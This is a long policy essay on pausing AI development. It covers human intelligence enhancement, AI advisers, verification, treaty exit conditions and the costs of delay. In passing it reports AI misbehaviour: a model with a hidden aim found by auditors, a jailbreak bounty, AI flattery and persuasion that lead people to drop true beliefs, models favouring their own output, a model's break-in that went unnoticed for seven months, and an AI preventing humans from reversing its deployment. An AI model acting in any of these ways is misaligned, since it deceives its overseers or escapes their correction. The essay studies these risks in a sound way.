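The auditors who found the hidden aim were examining a model no cleverer than themselves. To judge a cleverer one, people could raise their own intelligence, rely on AI advisers, or keep correcting their mistakes over generations. Raising intelligence would take decades, and correcting mistakes over generations might take centuries. AI advice is available now but is hard to check.

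### Enhancing people

Human enhancement means raising people's mental abilities by biological or technical means, and its keenest proponents want very large gains. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that getting through the arrival of AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that today's population couldn't solve in the few decades available. It proposes creating many people with IQs of about 205, seven standard deviations above the mean. By chance, such a person would be born about once in a trillion births, roughly ten times the number of births there have ever been.

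Parents can already buy the mildest form of enhancement, embryo selection. During IVF, a clinic reads the DNA of each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score. If the score explains a share v of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of n embryos gains about

G = 15 × e(n) × √(v/2)

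The expected gain in IQ from selecting an embryo, compared with choosing at random, depends partly on the standard deviation of IQ, which is 15 points, and on how many standard deviations the best of a number of random draws usually lies above the average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. The calculation counts only half of the genetic variation in a population because only about that much occurs between siblings. *Embryo selection*, an analysis of the methods of 2016, estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos with the best genetic score of the time, and an upper limit of 9 points with a score that explained a third of the variation in IQ.

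More embryos would help, but with diminishing returns, and a hundred would raise that limit to about 15 points. The true gains may also be smaller, because polygenic scores partly reflect the families people grew up in, which embryos from the same parents would share. Emily Merchant says in a UC Davis article that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only 5% among siblings. That drop would cut the gain from selection by about 40%. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* likewise describes substantial drops for cognitive and behavioural traits, though not for most others. Merchant adds that the education score explains almost none of the variation among people of colour. Embryo selection would be a poor way to improve humanity's judgement if it barely worked for most of the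 world's people.

Gene editing could go further than embryo selection, because parents would not be limited to the variants their embryos happened to have. But it would have to change many variants at once, which Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight says "may be quite a few years away" in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. One developer of the technology has calculated that the favourable versions of some 20,000 known variants add up to a predicted IQ of 1,700, but concedes that no such person is possible, since metabolism and the width of the birth canal would set limits long before that. Breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, but the chickens have a lot of health problems.

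Brain emulation, which would mean running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer, is probably much further off than gene editing. Scientists finished a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain only in 2024, and a map alone isn't enough to recreate what the brain does. An emulated researcher would have human values from the start, whereas developers have to put values into an AI. The same advantage is the best argument for the biological methods. But an emulation could copy itself a million times in a few hours, which would bring back some of the danger the pause was meant to avoid.

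### When enhanced adults could help

A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* pointed out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20–25 years. A defender of enhancement replied that 15–20 years might be enough, since the mathematician John von Neumann was doing important work by about 20. So a child from an embryo chosen next year could start to contribute between the early 2040s and the early 2050s, and the first heavily edited children would follow several years later.

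*FAQ*, a defence of enhancing children by changing the genes they inherit, says the usual objection is that AGI will arrive within a decade or two. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would not answer this objection. Enhancement fits much better with the MIRI draft, which allows for a halt of several decades, and *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky sees it as perhaps the main way out once people have delayed AGI. In theory, brain implants or drugs could enhance adults much sooner, but neither has yet produced anything like the gains proponents want.

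The prospect of enhancement might help before any enhanced child grows up. If people expected millions of human geniuses to cure diseases and invent new technology, they would have less reason to gamble on AGI for the same benefits.

### Would cleverer people be wiser?

*HIA and X-risk part 1* offers a quick argument that making people more intelligent would at least make AI less dangerous. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. The first premise is the weak point, because frontier AI might still be a century away if people had been less clever.

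A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* predicts the opposite, that more geniuses would bring the same disaster sooner by speeding up work on both AI's power and its safety. The commenter argues that most existing geniuses don't work on AI safety, and that geniuses have done more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. In this commenter's experience, raw intelligence and good decisions about AI are "somewhat orthogonal", or only weakly related. The cleverest people also don't usually run countries or companies, and the commenter doesn't think a few thousand more geniuses would change that.

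*HIA and X-risk part 2*, by the same proponent as *HIA and X-risk part 1*, takes such worries seriously and gives a long list of them. In practice, people can increase only what they can measure, which means IQ rather than kindness or conscientiousness. Enhancement would also help most with work that depends on difficult new ideas, such as basic AI research, and less with regulation, which depends more on explaining the danger patiently and giving politicians time to take it in.

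A pause would remove part of this problem, because enhanced people couldn't legally use their talents to make AI more capable. But inspectors would have the most trouble detecting theoretical work on ordinary computers, and exceptional intelligence helps most with that kind of research. Enhancement would therefore make a long pause more useful but harder to enforce.

Proponents reply that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental tasks too, and should improve with intelligence like any others. They admit that very clever people can deceive themselves, but expect self-deception to get harder as a danger becomes more vivid. For example, someone who understands how viruses spread doesn't need persuading to avoid a used needle. That seems right for dangers whose causes people understand, but it doesn't show that intelligence improves anyone's values. MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to speed up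 AI development because they mistakenly assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and they changed course in about 2003.

Even if enhanced people had better judgement, they would still make mistakes, and they would have far more power. If ordinary people take ten irreversible decisions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the overall risk is about 10%. If enhanced people are ten times as reliable but powerful enough to take a thousand such decisions, the overall risk rises to 63%. In an online debate about this objection, a supporter of enhancement answered that vastly more capable people could make the risk per decision much lower, and that having several of them with different values could keep any one from dominating. The critic still wanted AI development to stay paused until there was a global consensus to accept whatever risk remained.

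### AI as adviser

An AI adviser could improve on the people now in charge without being wise. In the exchange between Dai and MacAskill, another participant went further, suggesting that today's Claude already reasons better about philosophy than the American president, Elon Musk or the general public, and starts from better values, so people should hand philosophical questions over to AI. Dai replied that AI might give very different answers to different people, and wondered what Musk's chatbot, Grok, was telling him.

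Bentham's Bulldog gives a more cautious case for AI philosophers. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if AI falls short, it will probably get closer to them than people do. Like Dai, he notes that philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. People also know many things they can't verify, such as that distant stars still exist after they pass out of sight. Evolution didn't select people for skill at philosophy, but they acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence, and AI might do the same. His impression is that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students, though there is no agreed test for this.

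Dai expects AI to become wise more slowly than it becomes clever. Developers train models with huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and both are scarce in philosophy and long-term strategy. By the time AI can help with those subjects, it may already have done far more to speed up technology and the manipulation of people. He also fears that AI could make philosophy progress more slowly than it would without AI, by producing plausible bad arguments faster than people can see through them. The experiments on flattery and persuasion make this fear reasonable.

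### The difference a checker makes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to finish it. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A reliable checker lets people trust work they could not have done or followed themselves.

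No such checker exists for ethics. A philosopher could translate a moral argument into Lean and prove that its conclusion follows from its premises, but Lean can't establish that the premises are true, which is usually what people disagree about. Dai describes philosophy as a tree of arguments, objections and replies. If each one draws three responses, the tenth round contains about 59,000 responses. Nobody knows how far people must follow the tree before they can settle a question. AI could extend the tree much faster than people can read it, which would tempt them to let AI draw the conclusions too.

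Most questions lie somewhere between a proof and a moral theory.

| Question | How people can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Is this proof correct? | A computer checks each step |
| Does this scan show cancer? | Further tests, and whether cancer appears later |
| Will this method align a more capable AI? | Experiments on weaker AI, which may mislead |
| Is this long-term strategy wise? | The result, perhaps decades later and with no second attempt |
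| Is this moral theory right? | No agreed method |

Where people can eventually learn the right answer, AI can measurably improve expert judgement. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). The radiologists with AI missed about a quarter fewer cancers and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though chance could explain that difference. A similar trial of moral advice would have no later diagnosis to check the advice against.

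People can only partly check automated alignment research, in which AI does the work of making other AI safe. Anthropic's models outperformed human researchers on a safety problem where people could measure the result, but nobody can measure in advance whether a method will still work on a superintelligence. People would also first have to align the AI doing this research well enough to trust it. Dai adds that parts of alignment are philosophical, so if AI is poor at philosophy, people would have to do those parts themselves, which would delay the rest.

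*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that an aligned AI has to extend human concepts to situations nobody has faced, and that there may be no objectively correct way to do this. People may just care about extending them in their own way, even if they can't describe it. If so, an AI could reason flawlessly about ethics and still arrive at values that people would reject.

### Training a better philosopher

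Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to get round the lack of a checker. One is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade an AI on how well it reasons, rather than on whether they agree with it, and developers train it to do better. Each trained AI then grades the next. The method depends on graders being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many people can with the work of a great philosopher such as Derek Parfit.

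Tests by Epoch AI, a research group, give a reason to doubt that AI can do this reliably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work. A grader with that bias might reward successors for resembling it. Errors would also accumulate. If each AI had a 95% chance of grading the next one well, the chance of ten good gradings in a row would be about 60%. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, also doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

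The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would see which did best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust that one on the uncheckable ones. But a way of reasoning that produces good forecasts may not produce good ethics, because ethical conclusions depend heavily on the intuitions one starts with. If an AI starts with bad intuitions, careful reasoning may make its views more consistent without making them better.

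Shulman's plan also requires superintelligence, which a pause is supposed to prevent. Researchers could still test the approach on existing models during a pause, to see whether the models that forecast best also give moral advice that people find wise after long reflection. It would be encouraging if several very different models agreed, but less so if they had all learned from the same human writing.

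### Correction over generations

Human judgement has also improved slowly without enhancement or AI. In his reply under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says he is optimistic because humanity made so much progress over three thousand years, when the few people free to think about such things were often cut off from one another. A pause would let far more people continue that work.

Good institutions can make a group more reliable than its members. Dai's example is cryptography, his own field, where researchers publish their designs, rivals spend years trying to break them, and a public body turns the best into standards. Even this process sometimes fails. Some widely used systems with published security proofs turned out to have holes because the proofs made wrong assumptions about what an attacker could do. Dai says he would worry less about a design for safe AI if thousands of leading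 researchers had examined it like this for years or decades, which is much shorter than the thousands of years Ord has in mind. Cryptographers do have some way to check their designs, though, because anyone who breaks a code can prove it.

Another approach is to change the environment so that human flaws do less damage. One commenter on Dai's essay calls this "social refactoring" and suggests taxing innovations according to how much they disrupt society, which would give people more time to adapt to each one without requiring them to become wiser first.

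History is weaker evidence for moral progress than it seems. People judge the past by their present values, so even if values had drifted at random, each generation would still have seen improvement. Changes that earlier people would have welcomed by their own standards, such as fewer children dying, are more convincing, but better technology explains many of those. There has also been only one human history, and a civilisation that had destroyed itself could not study its own record.

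Dai doesn't find the record reassuring either. When another commenter cited the Age of Reason and the Enlightenment as fittingly grand names for an era, Dai called them examples of the overconfidence he was criticizing. Even people who try hard to correct their mistakes can take a long time to do so. MIRI took more than 20 years to go from trying to speed up AI to making a worldwide halt its priority, even though Dai thinks its co-founder Yudkowsky is better at changing his mind than 99% of people.

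### Do Dai's flaws resist both kinds of help?

Dai claims that the eight flaws he lists would be hard to fix with either AI or human enhancement. His claim is most convincing for moral theory and the nature of philosophy. Without a way to check answers, smarter people and smarter AI could produce more sophisticated arguments and still disagree.

Like AI, enhancement can't satisfy everyone's desire for status, because if everyone gained 30 IQ points, half of them would still be below the median. It might even intensify the competition, since many parents would buy it to give their children an advantage.

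His claim is weaker for overconfidence. Forecasters who record their predictions can find out how often they are wrong, and AI could make that feedback constant and easy to get. This would work only for questions that eventually get an answer, but someone who has often been wrong about those has good reason to be humble about the rest. AI could make manipulation either more or less of a problem. It can flatter people and talk them out of the truth, but people who heard two AIs argue were harder to mislead than people who heard only one.

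Strategic thinking also looks easier to improve than Dai suggests. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues that AI could match or surpass people at big-picture strategy, such as working out what mistakes Microsoft is making. Investors could check such advice against results within a few years. Advice about superintelligence is harder to learn from, because the most important decisions may come only once.

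### Dai's plan and his fallback

Dai's preferred plan combines an AI pause with human enhancement, so he evidently thinks something can be done about his flaws. In 2004 he was already recommending research into raising human intelligence. He later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with IQs of 180 or above, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up. Each new generation could then speed up work on the remaining problems. During the pause, he would also like researchers to study metaphilosophy and make AI competent at philosophy in its own right. He considers it "enormously risky" to go ahead without one or the other, even with AI that obeys people and accepts correction.

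Someone asked him what he would do if no pause happened and he had $1 billion to spend on AI labour at the critical moment. He said it would depend on what the AI was like, but that good strategic advice might be even more valuable than good philosophy. He meant strategy at the highest level, since companies will train AI to plan ordinary tasks anyway. He would start by asking the AI what questions he should ask and what else he should do with the money.

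Dai puts strategy first because people who are bad at philosophy but good at strategy can still recognise that they may be missing something, and slow down. People with the opposite strengths might understand the moral questions and still blunder into disaster. But he doesn't know how anyone could be sure an AI's strategic advice was sound, or how to get political leaders and the public to trust it. An AI brilliant at strategy would also be more dangerous if its aims were wrong. Dai thinks improving people's own strategic thinking would be safer, but he sees no obvious way to do that either, so he returns to pausing or slowing down.

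## When a pause could end

A pause that lasts until something has improved needs a way to tell when that has happened. Before they sign, governments will want to know what would end their obligations, but most proposals focus on the limits and include little about how they would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares seven ways to decide when a pause should end.

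Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, assumes an agreement like MIRI's draft, with a cap on training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO. The countries would raise the cap in steps, each time some condition held, until it was so high that the agreement had in effect ended. He also assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so members would keep their word mainly to protect their reputations.

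### How earlier treaties ended

Finke looked for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties from 1922 to 2017. None of the treaties sets criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can end. Most of their exit clauses apply to a country that wants to leave while the danger remains.

Two arms control treaties ended without anyone having shown that the weapons had become less dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 for an unlimited period. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from terrorists and rogue states, and because the Soviet Union no longer existed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to run for at least about 14 years, and would end two years after any member gave notice. Several members violated its terms or its spirit before Japan gave notice.

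These treaties may be a poor guide to AI. A ban on germ weapons doesn't need conditions for ending it, because nobody expects researchers to invent a safe germ weapon. But most supporters of an AI pause expect, or at least hope, that research will eventually remove the danger.

### Accuracy against verifiability

Finke judges an exit condition by four criteria. It is accurate if it is met only when the risks that led countries to pause have fallen. This has to be true even though companies that want to resume will do whatever satisfies the wording, and people who want the pause to continue may try to keep the condition from being met. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met and trusts the evidence. It preserves sovereignty if a country that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out, since a trapped country is more likely to cheat. It has precedent if similar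 conditions have worked before.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they were less afraid, they would care more about the other three.

A condition for ending a pause is hard to make both accurate and verifiable, because the most important facts are the hardest to establish. Everyone can agree on the date, but the date isn't evidence of whether researchers can align a superintelligence. Officials can turn a vague condition into a number, but companies will then work on improving the number.

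One of Finke's examples shows how a clear result can mislead. Developers offered testers rewards for jailbreaking a model (finding prompts that get past its safeguards). In 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

If a failure hasn't occurred in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 3,000 hours of testing without a complete break is consistent with one break every 1,000 hours, and the public uses a popular model for far longer than that. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what comes later, which is doubtful if people test models below the cap to decide whether to allow models above it.

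### Seven candidates

These are Finke's grades:

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
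| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the test to a later body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

An agreement with no exit condition would suit people who think nobody should ever build AI above a certain level. It could still end, because international law lets the members of a treaty dissolve it if they all consent. A member might also be able to leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, such as an outside country getting close to overtaking the members. Unanimous consent would probably reflect a real fall in risk, but the cap could also stay in place after the danger had passed. Finke rates the precedent for this option as low in his text but medium in his table.

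If a pause had a fixed term, members would vote at the end on whether to extend it. If AI companies expected the vote to fail, they could spend the last years of the pause preparing to scale up. Extensions also don't always hold. The United States and Russia extended New START, a ten-year nuclear treaty, by five years just before it expired, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended.

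A withdrawal clause protects sovereignty, but a country's departure is little evidence that AI has become safer. Members may also disagree about whether the departure is legitimate. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United Nations still doesn't recognise it.

Members could instead wait until existing AI stopped causing serious harm. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Finke points out that someone who wanted the pause to continue could stage an incident, and that a period without incidents under the cap wouldn't show that AI above it was safe. His high grade for verifiability looks generous, because people may not agree on whether an AI or its user caused some harm, and a count may be low only because nobody looked. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to discover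 a break-in by one of its models.

The cap could also rise once a single international project has replaced the competing companies. People could easily see whether the project existed, and it would have no competitors to race. But it would still need a rule for deciding when to go ahead. Governments may also hesitate to create something more powerful than themselves. If a particular country had to join before the cap rose, it could prolong the pause by staying out.

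Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy. Preparedness includes alignment research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks and lost jobs. A council of experts might estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. As printed, Finke's rule would end the agreement if it was substantially lowering that chance, which is presumably backwards. Governments that weighed the risks differently might resent having to act on the council's estimate.

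The council could stick to narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove limits on a model's harmful output or explain all of its output using concepts people understand. Finke doesn't recommend a particular test and thinks none of them would be enough alone.

The last option is to start the pause and let a new body work out the test. The countries that signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 weren't sure what to restrict, so they promised to do research and agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would impose the limits first and set the conditions for loosening them after seeing how the limits affected safety research. He can't grade the accuracy or verifiability of a test that nobody has written yet. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would similarly last until a new agency had written its rules.

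### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a combination of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members couldn't agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Extraordinary events would allow a country to leave on four months' notice.

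Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up and started building, a member would have time to leave and stay ahead. His clause protects a country that fears being overtaken. Scher and colleagues' draft instead requires a year's notice and sets strict exit terms, which protect everyone else from the country that leaves. Finke would drop his clause if no outside country could build frontier AI.

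The weakest point of his plan is how it handles disagreement among the members. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 countries. If each had a 95% chance of accepting the proposed conditions, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept would be only 18%. They would also have to agree on an extension, so a government that wanted to resume could refuse both the conditions and the extension and wait for the agreement to run out. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could decide instead.

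Deadlock would instead prolong the pause under Scher and colleagues' draft, which has no end date. Members would hold a review every three years, but either the United States or China could block a higher cap. Scher and colleagues admit that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on that being enough. Leaders can always shorten a long pause if research goes well, which would be much easier than getting 33 countries to renew a short one.

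### The tests that others propose

Supporters of a pause have suggested several tests of their own. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has two, which the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes in full. Before anyone lifted the ban, scientists would have to agree broadly that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and the public would have to support it strongly. The word "will" makes the first test stricter than it looks, because scientists might agree on a safe method and still doubt that companies in a race would use it.

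Neither test has a threshold, although polls could measure public support. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Opinion would have to change a great deal before anyone could claim strong support for building superintelligence. But people can approve of something dangerous, especially if persuasive AI has helped change their minds. Public support would show that the people who bear the risk have accepted it, but scientists would still have to judge how large the risk is.

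Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest that governments might require:

- an alignment field with years of success at solving problems
- agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

Leaders might add problems such as unemployment and concentration of power. The years of success would be the easiest to check, but researchers would have achieved that success on models below the cap.

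PauseAI words its test for ending a pause in two ways that differ in meaning. The first requires broad agreement, both technical and democratic, that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. The second requires that people can build "provably safe" AI. Most safe technologies would fail the second test. Nobody has proved, for example, that aeroplanes won't crash. Finke notes that many AI developers treat provable safety as out of reach, and if they are right, the second test amounts to a permanent ban. Even if a proof were possible and a computer could check it, people would still have to decide whether the property it proved was really safety.

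The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, has the ending that is easiest to verify. Congress would first have to pass laws that provided for federal approval of AI products, shared the gains with workers, and protected communities and the environment from new data centres. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so it would be clear when it was over. But Congress could do all this before anyone knew whether the laws worked.

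Holden Karnofsky, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a less demanding test in 2023. He would end a pause once it was clear how to make some further progress with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again before the risk became more than negligible. Researchers would need to be sure they would spot early signs of any dangerous ability that people weren't ready for. They would only have to judge the next step, which is easier than judging superintelligence, and each step would give them new evidence.

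However, even negligible risks add up. If each step carried a 0.1% risk, 100 steps would carry a risk of nearly 10%, so governments would need to limit the total risk across all the steps.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies three requirements for safe development: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back. Most of the tests above measure only the first. Karnofsky's also depends on the other two, because people have to notice that the next step is dangerous and then stop. It seems right for any exit condition to depend on all three, since a government that can't reimpose a limit should be much more careful about lifting it.

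### How would anyone know that people were ready?

All these tests rely on people to apply them competently, and Dai doubts that they can. His Long Self-Correction would continue until people could "rightly justify reshaping the universe according to our volition", but he fears that they might end it too early "out of collective overconfidence". One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and one commenter suspected that the answer would be "never". Another reader suggested modelling the tension between technology and politics mathematically, testing the model against history, and calling humans safe once the model showed a stable system.

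The table applies Finke's criteria to five possible tests for when this kind of pause could end. Finke did not choose these tests, and neither he nor Dai grades tests of this kind. The grades in the table are rough.

| Evidence that people are ready | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' confidence in their forecasts matches the results | Low | High | Medium | Low |
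| People keep true beliefs when a strong AI argues against them | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Separate groups reach the same moral conclusions after long study | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A century passes without a man-made catastrophe | Low | High | Low | Low |
| A panel certifies that humanity is wise enough | Unknown | Low | Low | Low |

Researchers already know how to run the first two tests. They can score forecasts, and in the COVID-19 experiment they counted how many people gave up a right answer when an AI argued against it. About half did, which leaves plenty of room for measurable improvement. The tests cover two of Dai's eight flaws, overconfidence and being easy to manipulate, fairly well. But someone could do well on both tests and still want to use superintelligence for something terrible.

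A century without disaster might show only that people had been lucky, or that the pause had kept dangerous technology away from them. Agreement between separate groups would be better evidence about values, particularly if the groups had started with very different views and hadn't influenced each other. It would still be ambiguous, since the groups might share a bias or have all listened to the same AI.

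It is also unclear who should be tested. If only leaders had to pass, an election could replace them a month later. If whole populations had to pass, an international body might have to declare a country's citizens unfit to decide their own future, and few governments would sign an agreement that allowed this.

People could never gather enough evidence that they were ready to make decisions that can't be undone. By the 3/n rule, they would have to make about 300 such decisions without a disaster before anyone could be 95% confident that they got fewer than one in 100 disastrously wrong. If they weren't ready, they would probably cause a disaster before they reached 300.

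### Who would certify the judges?

Someone would have to decide from this evidence that people were ready. If the judges still had the flaws the pause was meant to fix, their verdict would be unreliable. A second panel could check their verdict, but its own verdict would need checking too.

Overconfidence makes this worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people have corrected themselves. A panel says they have 95% of the time when it is true and, because the panel is overconfident, 80% of the time when it is false. A favourable verdict then raises the chance that they have corrected themselves from 20% to only 23%. Three favourable verdicts in a row would raise it to about 30%, and that assumes each panel makes its mistakes independently, which is unlikely when all the judges come from the same flawed population.

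A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes someone trying to find the prime factors of an enormous number. After a hundred years of honest work, they have found only 2 and 7. A hypnotist then convinces them that the answer is 2 × 2. Anyone could catch this mistake by multiplying, but nobody can check a moral theory that way. Another commenter replied that the number has the same factors whatever method people use to look for them, whereas people's values may be whatever they arrive at by a process they endorse. If so, no panel could certify that people had found the right values, though it might still detect that someone had manipulated them.

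The regress stops wherever an external check can prove the judges wrong. People with poor eyesight can learn from an eye chart that they need glasses, and overconfident forecasters can learn from their results. Fallible people can therefore sometimes assess themselves, but they don't yet have an external check on their views about morality or the nature of philosophy, and both are on Dai's list of flaws.

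### Ways round the regress

Governments could use the measurable tests to prolong a pause, but not to end it. If leaders were still badly overconfident, or ordinary people still gave up true beliefs whenever an AI argued against them, that would be a good reason to wait. Passing the tests would show only that the most obvious flaws had gone. This is a good use of imperfect tests, but it leaves open what else people would need to see before ending a pause.

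Judges who were less likely to approve wrongly would also help. In the example above, if the rate of wrong approval fell from 80% to 20%, the chance that people were ready would be 54% after one favourable verdict, much higher than two extra panels would make it. As in cryptography, rivals could look for each other's mistakes. A panel could include people from hostile countries and opposed moral traditions, and reward anyone who found a serious fault in its reasoning. Such a panel would still miss the faults that everyone shared.

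A fixed standard from outside the process might catch some of those. One commenter suggested holding future people to the values of humanity in 2026. If nearly everyone came to want something that people in 2026 would have hated, a destructive ideology might have taken over. The commenter recognized that this standard could also preserve present mistakes, as it would have done in earlier centuries. It would work better as a warning than as a veto. Future judges could still depart from the old values, but they would have to explain why.

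Small, reversible steps help most, because the judges then only have to decide whether humanity could undo the next step if it turned out badly, which is easier than deciding whether humanity is wise. This fits Ord's version of the Long Reflection, in which people judge radical technologies one at a time.

If governments wanted to raise the cap on training compute a hundredfold, seven doublings would be enough. At one doubling for each of Scher and colleagues' three-yearly reviews, that would take 21 years. After each increase, governments could lower the cap again for a few months to show that they still could. If companies or voters wouldn't accept even a brief return to the old limit, the increase was less reversible than it had seemed, and the next one should wait.

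Such a rehearsal would not undo every effect. People can't take back model weights once others have downloaded them, or forget a better algorithm. A long series of acceptable steps could also lead somewhere nobody would have chosen at the start, because people would judge each step by values that earlier steps had already changed. The record of old values would help here.

This method stops working when the next step is an AI that could prevent people from reversing that step, or could give its owners the power to prevent them. Governments can't try that step out first. They could refuse to take it, or decide that people had improved enough to risk it, but they would still have no one who could reliably judge whether that was true.

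## What waiting costs, and whether a pause would become permanent

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and they would keep dying while governments waited for proof that people were ready. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that even an enormous delay could be worthwhile, and in 2026 that people now alive should usually want a short one. The two arguments are compatible because only the first counts people who might live in the future.

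### If every future life counts

Bostrom's 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", points out that humanity loses a vast number of possible lives for every year it delays settling space. Avoiding extinction still matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses a tiny share of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it.

Suppose that future would last T years. A delay of d years loses d/T of it, and lowering the chance of extinction by Δ saves Δ of it on average. The longest worthwhile delay is then

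d = Δ × T.

If humanity's future would last a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. A one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by more than one in a billion.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected in 2023 that this reasoning depends on several doubtful assumptions. One is that people now alive are replaceable, so that nothing would be lost if equally happy strangers painlessly took their place. Another is that a civilisation that settled space after a million years' delay would be just as good. Barnett finds this hard to reconcile with the fear that human values are too fragile to put into AI, since fragile values could also drift over a million years of ordinary history.

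### If only people now alive count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to a heart patient's choice about risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die anyway without superintelligence.

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching it now is better than never launching it when

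(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. And few people value extra centuries in proportion to their length. As Bostrom says, most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

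People can also launch later, when researchers have made AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the chance of catastrophe if people launched today, and r the speed at which research reduces that chance. Someone who waits t years can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The best time to launch is

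t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if that is negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
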